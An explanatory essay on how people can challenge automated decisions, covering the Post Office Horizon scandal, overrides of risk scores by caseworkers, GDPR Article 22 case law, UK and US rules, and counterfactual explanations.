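Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept computer records out of court unless the party relying on them showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the records. Parliament repealed it on the advice of the Law Commission. Courts in England and Wales now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.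 If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it wasn't.

The Law Commission worded the presumption to cover "mechanical instruments" and meant this to include computers, according to IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020). Computers fit the phrase poorly because software can handle millions of transactions correctly and fail on one unusual sequence, whereas a faulty scale tends to misweigh everything. In Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the barrister Paul Marshall argues that the Law Commission wrongly assumed that most computer errors are either obvious to the operator or the operator's own fault.

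Even a very reliable system can produce unreliable evidence of guilt. Suppose that 10,000 branches each submit accounts every month and the software creates a false shortfall in one set of accounts out of 10,000, or 12 a year. If theft causes another 88 shortfalls a year, then 12% of shortfalls are the computer's fault, even though the computer is right 99.99% of the time. A jury that heard only the 99.99% figure would badly underestimate the chance that the defendant was innocent.

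Operators can rebut the presumption in theory, but the evidence they need is usually inside the system. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, an opinion article by a member of the House of Lords, points out that this puts the burden on whoever is least able to meet it. The Post Office made matters worse by not telling the people it was prosecuting about bugs it knew of.

The number of convictions the presumption caused is uncertain. Solicitors Journal calls the repeal of section 69 "fatal" for the sub-postmasters. However, the journalist Nick Wallis, who has covered the scandal for years, writes in *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* (Post Office Scandal) that to his knowledge nobody ever quoted the presumption in a sub-postmaster's case. Many defendants also pleaded guilty, so no court examined the software in their cases. Section 69 was also a weak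 safeguard. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for a shop's computerised tills because she was familiar with how they worked. The Post Office could probably have found a witness to vouch for Horizon. The failure to disclose known bugs seems to have done more damage than the presumption, though the presumption made it easier for the Post Office to avoid looking for bugs.

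### How the sub-postmasters won

Alan Bates lost his branch in Wales after refusing to pay for shortfalls he could not explain. He and 554 others sued the Post Office together, with money from a litigation funder in return for a share of any award. Hundreds of unexplained shortfalls among people who had never met suggest a fault in the software, whereas a single one looks like theft or carelessness.

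The claimants could also afford an expert, who gained access to Fujitsu's records of known errors through the litigation. A former Fujitsu engineer testified about the remote changes to accounts. In March 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the contract did not make sub-postmasters liable for a shortfall just because Horizon displayed one. In December he ruled that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust".

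The Post Office spent more than £100 million fighting the case, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. It settled for £57.75 million, but after legal and funding costs the claimants were left with about £12 million, a little over £20,000 each. The operators proved their case some 20 years after the first false shortfalls, and the settlement did not cover what many of them had lost.

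The judgment led to much larger remedies. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed most of the rest. The Post Office itself had secured more than 700 convictions. Elkington, in *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt*, gives a total of over 900, including cases brought by other prosecutors. By 30 September 2026 the redress schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that the inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

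### An unreformed rule

The presumption remains in force. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it between January and April 2025 and promised to summarise the responses "in due course", but appears not to have done so. It proposed that any reform cover evidence that software generates, including AI and automated fraud detection, but not evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and breathalyser readings.

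The main worry about making the prosecution prove that each device worked is delay. Nearly every prosecution now involves a computer, so defendants could slow down cases in which nobody seriously doubts the evidence. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) suggest in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* that the prosecution should bear the burden, but that the level of scrutiny should vary with the type of system. This seems sensible, since a court needs less assurance about a digital photograph than about a score used to accuse somebody of fraud.

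By March 2026 the government was planning to change the rules of criminal procedure instead. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), peers welcomed the plan but complained that it left the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how a person without proper access to a system could argue that it had gone wrong, which was the problem Castleton had faced.

The public inquiry has not yet published its findings on how the prosecutions came about. Its first volume covered the human impact and compensation. In July its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) that he was still "some months" from completing the other five, and in mid-November the inquiry's website listed only the first.

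### Staff who work under a score

Most operators who disagree with a computer face pressure that is less visible than the risk of prison. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed staff on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline. The staff had overridden wrong risk scores more often than correct ones, but they described pressure from the organisation not to disagree with the scores too often. They also had little information about how the model produced the scores.

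Staff sometimes disagreed with the model because they were judging a different risk, not because either had made an error. The model predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, while staff were mainly asking whether the child was safe now. A child can be safe now and still be likely to be removed later. A manager who treats every such override as a departure from the evidence penalises staff for assessing immediate safety, which their job requires.

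In a lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth, patients and their families allege that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from an automated tool's predictions. Its subsidiary NaviHealth used the tool, nH Predict, to estimate how long elderly patients would need care in a nursing home after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs in the case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, also allege that the company used these predictions in place of doctors' judgement and ended payments too early. Patients have brought a similar case against another insurer, Humana.

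Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported for the news site STAT in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. If that target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, a case manager with 20 patients, each predicted to stay 20 days, would have had four spare days in total. One patient who needed an extra week would have put her over the target unless she sent others home early, so she could have overridden any single prediction but not many of them.

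UnitedHealth denies the allegations and says that nH Predict is a guide for planning a patient's care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue. The plaintiffs had pointed to policy documents that promised decisions by clinical staff and doctors. The case then moved to discovery, in which the parties exchange evidence, and no court appears to have decided whether the allegations are true.

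### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares operators who take the blame for a system they barely control to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but in a moral crumple zone the nearest human absorbs the legal and moral damage, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

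In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Federal investigators found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had turned off the car's built-in emergency braking for automated driving, and a few months before the crash it had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

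Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and the investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. But they also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when a machine nearly always works. Elish's idea is most useful as a warning about how blame gets divided, and it applies even when the operator is partly at fault. The sub-postmasters were in a worse position than Vasquez, since many had made no mistake.

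Organisations can also create a crumple zone by requiring human approval. An agency that requires a caseworker to confirm every fraud flag can name her as the person responsible for each wrong decision, even if she had two minutes per case and no information beyond the flag.

### What makes dissent possible

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes Sterz and colleagues' argument that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise problems, control over her own actions and the motivation to do the job properly. Tiredness reduces a caseworker's control over her actions, and boredom reduces her motivation. The cases above suggest that most of these conditions depend on the employer.

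Operators who lack formal authority to disagree with a system may do so secretly. Saxena and colleagues (2021) studied a child-welfare agency in Wisconsin where an assessment of a child's needs also determined how much foster parents were paid. Caseworkers who thought the payment was too low learned which answers would raise it. They may have been right about the families, but the false answers stayed in the child's record, and managers could not learn from unrecorded disagreements. An open override would have been better. An override must also suspend the consequences of the disputed decision to be useful. The Post Office's Horizon system would have done much less harm if sub-postmasters could have marked a shortfall as disputed and gone on trading without owing the money.

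Checking an AI's decisions takes time. Faas and colleagues gave 12 people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had marked, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said that the process only sped up payment for routine treatments. If the figure is right, the doctors cannot have read the patients' files, even if they had the authority to approve the claims.

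An operator who disputes a system also needs evidence from outside it, as the hotline staff had. Castleton had only Horizon's reports, which contained the error. For an AI system, someone would also have to keep the input, the output and the version of the model that produced it, because the vendor may have replaced that version by the time anyone investigates.

Aviation shows how to protect people who report problems. American pilots and controllers can report incidents confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally imposes no fine or suspension for an unintentional breach of the rules if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A benefits agency could similarly promise not to penalise caseworkers for honest overrides that turn out to be wrong. That promise would offer little protection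 if the agency also ranked caseworkers by how many flags they confirmed.

None of this helps if the people who receive a complaint can ignore it. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, an Australian benefits officer, warned the head of her department that an automated scheme known as Robodebt was charging people for debts they did not owe. The scheme continued for more than two years. At the Post Office, complaints from sub-postmasters and politicians led to the appointment of independent investigators, Second Sight, but the Post Office dismissed them in 2015 and ended its mediation scheme. It did not have to answer the complaints until a judge ordered it to. An organisation that wants to hear about faults sooner needs someone to investigate complaints who can see the records, must reply by a deadline and does not depend on the system's manager for their job.

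### When overrides do harm

A serious argument against making overrides easy is that they can bring back the inconsistency and prejudice that often lead employers and courts to adopt scores. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. People hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers could overrule it, but those who did so more often than others ended up with workers who left sooner. These managers presumably thought they knew something the test had missed, but on average they were wrong.

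A 2011 Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

Overrides had the opposite effect in Allegheny County. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared four years of the hotline staff's decisions with what the model would have decided alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated was 9 percentage points under the staff, and would have been 20 points under the model. A smaller gap does not prove that the staff made better decisions, and the results on accuracy were more mixed. Still, restricting overrides there to prevent bias would probably have increased the disparity.

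A general rule for or against overrides would therefore be wrong for some of these workplaces. An organisation can instead record each override and the reason for it, find out later how the case turned out, and compare the results for different groups of people. It should do the same for a sample of cases in which the operator agreed with the system. The comparison could show a manager that an operator who overrides unusually often is usually right.

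## What legal rights do people have to challenge an automated decision?

A claimant whose payments stop because a caseworker confirmed a wrong fraud flag has to rely on her legal rights, which vary a great deal between countries. In the EU, she would start with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main European law on personal data, which has applied since 2018.

### The wording of Article 22

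Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly" affects them. Stopping someone's housing benefit has a legal effect because it ends a payment they are legally entitled to. Refusing a loan is the standard example of a similarly significant effect, and the GDPR's preamble also mentions recruitment without any human involvement. A flag that only delays a payment is harder to classify, because a week's delay may matter little to one claimant but may cause another to lose their home.

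The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban, although its wording suggests a right that people have to invoke. In its first judgment on the article, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court held that an organisation can be in breach even if nobody objects.

The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A benefits agency has no contract with its claimants, and their consent is doubtful when refusing might leave them unable to pay rent. The agency would therefore need a law that authorises automated decisions. The preamble allows such laws for monitoring fraud and tax evasion, so a government could probably pass one.

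Even under an exception, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. The text guarantees these three rights only where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, and otherwise requires the authorising law to provide "suitable measures". The CJEU has held that these measures must include at least the same three rights. This matters for benefit claimants, since a law is the only exception that an agency is likely to use.

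The agency normally has a month to respond to her request. Article 22 does not require the agency to resume payments in the meantime. It also sets no standard for the human who intervenes, though courts and regulators have added some requirements.

### A credit score that counts as a decision

The 2023 judgment, usually known as SCHUFA, concerned a German woman whom the court calls OQ. A lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a company that uses people's characteristics to predict how likely they are to repay. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but claimed that the factors it used and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

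The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She took the case to a Wiesbaden court, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

If producing a score could not count as an automated decision, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had not made a decision, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The CJEU thought this would make Article 22 easy to circumvent. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks in Germany almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

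The judgment allows SCHUFA to keep producing credit scores if one of the exceptions to Article 22 applies, and the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provides one. The data protection lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that, in practice, the duties under Article 22 now fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

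"Strongly" is also vague. A bank that rejects 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores clearly draws strongly on the scores, but this is much less clear for a bank that reads the applicants' bank statements and rejects 60. The Verfassungsblog (2023) analysis notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, so a court elsewhere could find that local lenders depend less on the score.

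### What a company has to explain

The second major case began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. The agency then sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good. It said that it had given equal weight to certain "socio-demographic data" about her, but would not say more because of trade secrecy.

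An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done its duty, although the agency had told CK nothing new. CK sued again, and the court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. He said it should give her her personal data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. It should also give her a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that it had told the truth.

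In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of an automated decision, including how it came about and which of their data the system used. The court derived this right from Article 15, the GDPR's right of access, and reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand.

However, the court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court in Vienna could instead find it enough for the agency to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a benefits agency might tell a claimant that her score would have been below the threshold if two other claimants had not shared her address, and she could reply that she lives in a hostel.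 She could not learn from this explanation whether the model treats hostel residents unfairly in general. Researchers disagree about how much such explanations help people contest decisions.

The ruling on trade secrets is probably more important for disputes about AI. Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data when that access would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that a country cannot decide this in advance. A company that claims a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. CK might never see the formula, but a judge could, and could appoint someone who understands it. Such a rule would have helped Lee Castleton, the sub-postmaster who could not find the fault in Horizon because Fujitsu had the records.

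CK's case also shows how long it can take to enforce the right. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the first Austrian court had found in her favour, and the case then had to return to the court in Vienna.

### Thirty seconds with a caseworker

All of this depends on the word "solely". *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, describes the word as a long-standing concern because an organisation might escape the rule by adding a token human.

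Suppose a fraud score flags 585 claims in a year and a caseworker confirms 570 of them, spending 30 seconds on each flag, or less than five hours in total. The agency would argue that a person made every decision, so Article 22 does not apply. If that is right, a claimant loses the protection of the ban and the three safeguards, and perhaps also the explanation that CK won, since the GDPR guarantees it only for automated decisions. She could still appeal through the ordinary process for benefit decisions, but she might have to do so without knowing how the score influenced the result.

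European data protection authorities rejected this argument in guidelines adopted in 2018. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't specify how long a review should take.

Dutch courts have disagreed about whether humans were meaningfully involved when Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers after its software detected signs of fraud. The drivers argued that their dismissal was automated. Uber replied that a specialist team in Kraków had investigated and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. In March 2021 a district court in Amsterdam accepted this as human involvement. In April 2023 the court of appeal reversed the decision because Uber had not shown that its employees' role was "much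 more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained, for instance, what qualified them to judge the cases, and they had not spoken to the drivers.

The appeal court's approach seems better, mainly because it made Uber prove what its employees in Kraków had done, which drivers had no way of knowing. Claimants have the same problem when they cannot find out whether a caseworker opened their file.

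If only 90 of the 585 flags are right, at least 480 of the caseworker's 570 confirmations are wrong. A court with those figures would have good reason to call her review symbolic, though her high confirmation rate alone would not prove it. Few claimants would be able to obtain the figures.

Under SCHUFA, the claimant could also argue that the fraud score is itself the decision. If an outside company calculates the score and sends it to the agency, a court could accept this argument however long the caseworker spends on the score, provided that she relies on it strongly. The argument is weaker if the agency runs the software itself, because the CJEU was worried about a gap between the organisation that makes a score and the one that uses it. The judgment may still reach well beyond credit. On the day it came out, the Hamburg data protection commissioner compared AI systems to credit agencies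 because they are often used to prepare decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

### Proposals to change Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The proposal is separate from the regulation that postponed parts of the AI Act. The law firm Steptoe wrote in *The European Commission published its proposed reform* that the proposal would "significantly alter" the EU's approach to automated decisions. The new article would have listed the conditions under which such decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them.

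The Commission also wanted to clarify what "necessary" means in the contract exception. On a strict reading, a phone company cannot claim it is necessary to automate a credit check that an employee could do. Under the proposal, having an employee who could make the decision would not stop the company from automating it. The change would make little difference to benefit claimants but could matter a lot to someone like CK.

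The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, appear to have dropped the new structure from their first draft in February 2026, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had campaigned against the change. But a later draft that the Council of the EU (2026) considered in May still had the sentence about contracts in its preamble, along with an instruction to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated systems. A preamble does not bind courts as an article does, though the CJEU relied heavily on the GDPR's preamble in both of its judgments.

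The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* describes changes to the rules on pseudonymised data, cookies and reporting security incidents, and does not mention automated decisions. The European Parliament should agree its position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the two will then negotiate. Until they finish, Article 22 applies as before.

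### Explanations under the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask an organisation that used an AI system in a decision about them for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a person made the decision on the basis of the system's output. It covers most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit and public benefits, if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

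The article does not give people a right to human review or to have the decision changed. It also applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right, so it mainly helps people whose cases fall outside Article 22 because a human was involved in the decision. This includes the claimant whose caseworker took 30 seconds, if the fraud score counts as high-risk.

It is unclear whether she can use Article 86 yet. The article is in a chapter that began to apply on 2 August 2026, so on a literal reading the right already exists. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in another chapter, which legislators postponed to December 2027 for these uses, and an agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved is also postponed, so even if the right exists, many people who have it would not know to use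 it.

### Blocked accounts and platform work

The EU has more detailed rules for two groups who often deal with automated decisions. The first rules, in the Digital Services Act, cover users of online platforms and have applied to platforms generally since February 2024. If a platform removes a user's posts, makes them less visible, stops the user earning money from them or suspends the user's account, it must give reasons and disclose whether it used automated means. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge.

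Platforms must not decide these complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Supervision may not require a person to read each complaint, so human involvement can be token here too.

A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the user pays nothing or a nominal fee. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to follow the decision, and the user can still go to court. The smallest companies are exempt from these duties.

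The Platform Work Directive goes furthest. It protects people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, and it covers decisions that automated systems "support" rather than make. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The company must give written reasons for such a decision, or for refusing to pay for work, no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker may ask for a review and must receive a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the company must correct it quickly or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

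The directive also protects the staff who oversee these systems from dismissal or discipline for doing that job, including overriding a decision. No comparable rule specifically protected Horizon's helpline staff or the case managers in the UnitedHealth lawsuit. If the directive had been in force when Uber deactivated the drivers, the Dutch courts could have started from a clear duty to have a person decide, but they would still have had to judge whether the employees in Kraków had really made the decisions.

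Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a driver normally cannot enforce the directive against a private company and may have to wait until her parliament passes the necessary law.

### The United Kingdom after the Data (Use and Access) Act

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now automate significant decisions on any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, except a new category of pre-approved interests. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information on health, ethnicity or religion.

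People can still contest a significant decision made without a human. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let her make her case, and provide human intervention if she asks. A British company can use a computer to turn down a mobile phone customer without showing that automation was necessary, as long as it offers these safeguards afterwards.

The Act also defines when a decision is solely automated, which European courts have had to work out for themselves. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. "Meaningful" is still vague, but it should rule out a caseworker's 30-second review more clearly than "solely" does. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, which might clarify the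 test or weaken it without a new Act of Parliament.

The CJEU decided SCHUFA after the UK had left the EU, so British courts may take it into account but don't have to follow it. A British borrower may therefore have to establish that her credit score was itself a decision, without a binding ruling to rely on.

There is a reasonable case for the British approach of relying on safeguards instead of a ban. Many automated decisions are harmless or quicker than the human alternative, and a ban with wide exceptions may add paperwork without making decisions fairer. But safeguards shift the burden to the individual. They protect only people who notice a bad decision and have the energy to dispute it, whereas a ban requires the company to justify itself before it automates.

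### Due process in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. People challenging a government body can rely on the Constitution, which forbids the government to take away liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York could not stop welfare payments before giving the recipient a hearing. An American claimant may therefore have an important advantage over a European one, because she may be able to contest the decision before she loses the money. The Supreme Court later allowed less protection for other benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it told courts to weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, how much extra safeguards would help, and what they would cost the government.

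Teachers in Houston used the same principle to challenge an algorithm. Their school district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS kept the program secret. The district did not check the scores, and an expert for the teachers' union, who had limited access to the software, could not reproduce them. A mistake in one teacher's data could affect other teachers' scores, and the district would not correct one score without rerunning the analysis for everyone.

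In May 2017 a federal judge refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim, reasoning that they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. He rejected their separate claim that the scores were too unreliable to use at all, so the remaining dispute was about whether teachers could check them. The district settled that October, before trial, and agreed not to fire teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

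The judge dealt with trade secrets differently from the CJEU. SAS could keep its program secret, but the district might then have to stop using it for dismissals. Stopping its use protects everyone affected at once, without anyone having to understand the program. The CJEU's approach is more useful to a person who wants to know what happened in her own case, and it leaves the system in use while a court examines it.

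Due process challenges do not always succeed. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score calculated by a secret method when sentencing Eric Loomis to prison. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers about himself that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It required written warnings about the score's limits and barred judges from treating it as decisive. The judge's involvement helped protect the use of the score from challenge, much as a caseworker's signature can take a decision outside Article 22.

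### American companies and state laws

Private companies do not owe anyone due process, so a person turned down by a bank has to rely on laws for particular industries. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a rejected applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her dispute an error in her credit file, and the credit agency must usually investigate within 30 days. Both laws apply whether a human or a computer made the decision, so she does not have to show that it was solely automated. But neither law requires the lender to reconsider once it has given accurate reasons.

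Colorado's AI Act, a general law passed in 2024, would have let people appeal against harmful decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and credit, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It keeps a right to correct wrong data and to ask for a meaningful human review, but companies need only provide the review as far as is commercially reasonable. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so people cannot sue under it if a company ignores their request.

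California's privacy agency has issued rules for companies that exceed a certain size or handle a lot of personal data. From 1 January 2027, these companies must tell people before using automated technology for significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs or healthcare, and must explain on request how they reached a decision. They must also let people opt out unless an exception applies, such as when the company lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The rules do not cover government agencies, so they would not help a benefit claimant.

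The agency's early drafts also covered tools that substantially helped a human to decide. After businesses objected, the agency limited the final rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules don't apply to a company if an employee knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A loan officer who glances at a score for 30 seconds would probably fail that test, but to prove it, an applicant would need records that only the lender has.

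## What does a person need to contest a decision besides an explanation?

An accurate explanation can still be of little use to the person who receives it. Suppose the benefits agency's database has merged a claimant's record with that of another woman with the same name and date of birth. The claimant's file now shows €600 a month in undeclared wages that the other woman earned, so the fraud score flags the claimant.

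A claimant can learn from an explanation why her score was high. If she seeks recourse, by changing her circumstances to get a lower score next time, she accepts that this score was right. To contest the flag, she needs evidence that the wages counted as hers belong to somebody else.

### The smallest change that alters the decision

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), and it has become the standard way to explain a single automated decision to a layperson. If x is the claimant's record and f(x) is the decision, the method looks for the record x′ that

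minimises distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

Somebody has to define the distance, and a common way is to divide each change by how much that item typically varies between people, then add up the results.

Suppose a simplified fraud score gives one point for every €20 of monthly rent and one for every €20 of undeclared wages, and flags anyone with 70 points or more. The claimant's rent of €840 gives her 42 points and the other woman's wages add 30, for a total of 72. Lowering either amount by €41 would bring her below 70. If rents typically vary by €200 and undeclared wages by €100, dividing €41 by each figure gives a distance of about 0.2 for rent and 0.4 for wages, so the method selects the change in rent. The agency tells her that it would not have flagged her if her rent had been €41 lower.

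This is true, and she might act on it by moving to a cheaper flat. Her score would then fall below the threshold, but the other woman's wages would still be in her file. Without those wages she would have had 42 points, far below the threshold. If the agency had measured distance differently, she might have received an explanation about wages and seen the mistake at once.

### Evidence that a decision is wrong

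*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) tries to define the evidence that should, by an organisation's own standards, make it reverse a decision. Suppose an agency flags claimants for possible fraud. Let p(x) be the true probability of fraud given accurate information about the claimant, and let τ be the probability above which the agency has chosen to flag people. The agency should flag the claimant if p(x) > τ. In practice it uses a model's estimate of p(x) based on the claimant's file, and both the estimate and the file may be wrong.

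They call a decision epistemically incorrect if it differs from the one the true probability would have implied, and normatively incorrect if it doesn't match the facts. An honest claimant with an accurate file can receive a decision that is epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. The agency accepted many such mistakes in advance when it chose a low threshold.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove a limit on finding mistakes by comparing an explanation with common sense, as legal scholars have hoped people could do. Even if the person's common sense is correct, a conflict with the explanation shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near her case. A model they trained on German credit data rejected one applicant but would have accepted the same person for a loan 38 marks larger. That looks absurd, but the mistake may be accepting the larger loan rather than rejecting the smaller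 one.

For example, suppose that a lender wants to approve only people who are more likely than not to repay, but its model also approves people whose chance is between 25% and 50%. It rejects an applicant with a 20% chance and accepts a nearly identical one with a 26% chance. The first applicant can rightly complain of inconsistency, but the lender's mistake was to accept the second. (The German credit model was a deliberately overfitted one that was right 68% of the time, when approving everybody would have been right 70% of the time. It shows that such conflicts are possible, and says little about how often they occur in practice.)

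Wrong data is a much stronger ground for contesting a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues mention public records that belong to a different person with the same name. If the claimant can prove her true details, and the model would not have flagged her on those details, the agency should withdraw the flag. This argument assumes that the model is right whenever its inputs are right, which the agency can hardly deny while it keeps using the model. But she can make the argument only if the agency shows her the file and lets her, or someone acting for her, rerun the model on the corrected data.

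New evidence can also overturn a decision based on accurate data. A student accused of cheating can show her drafts, and a claimant flagged for sharing an address can show that she lives in a hostel. Freiesleben and colleagues present a theorem that considering more evidence never raises the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the decision-maker's probabilities are exact both with and without the added evidence.

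The proof works in general only if the threshold is 50%. Suppose the agency flags anyone with more than an 8% chance of fraud, and 100 claimants each have a 5% chance. It flags none of them and should expect five mistakes. New evidence then clears 50 of them and puts the other 50 at 10%. The agency flags those 50, about 45 of whom are honest, so its expected mistakes rise from five to 45. It may still prefer this outcome, because a low threshold implies that it considers a missed fraud much worse than a false alarm. The hostel resident's evidence should still count, but an agency that reads more evidence will not necessarily accuse fewer honest people.

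The remaining ground for contesting a decision is that equally accurate models disagree about the person. Developers could usually have built many such models from the same data, for instance by changing the random number that training starts from. Suppose that 70 out of 100 of these models flag the claimant and 30 don't. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

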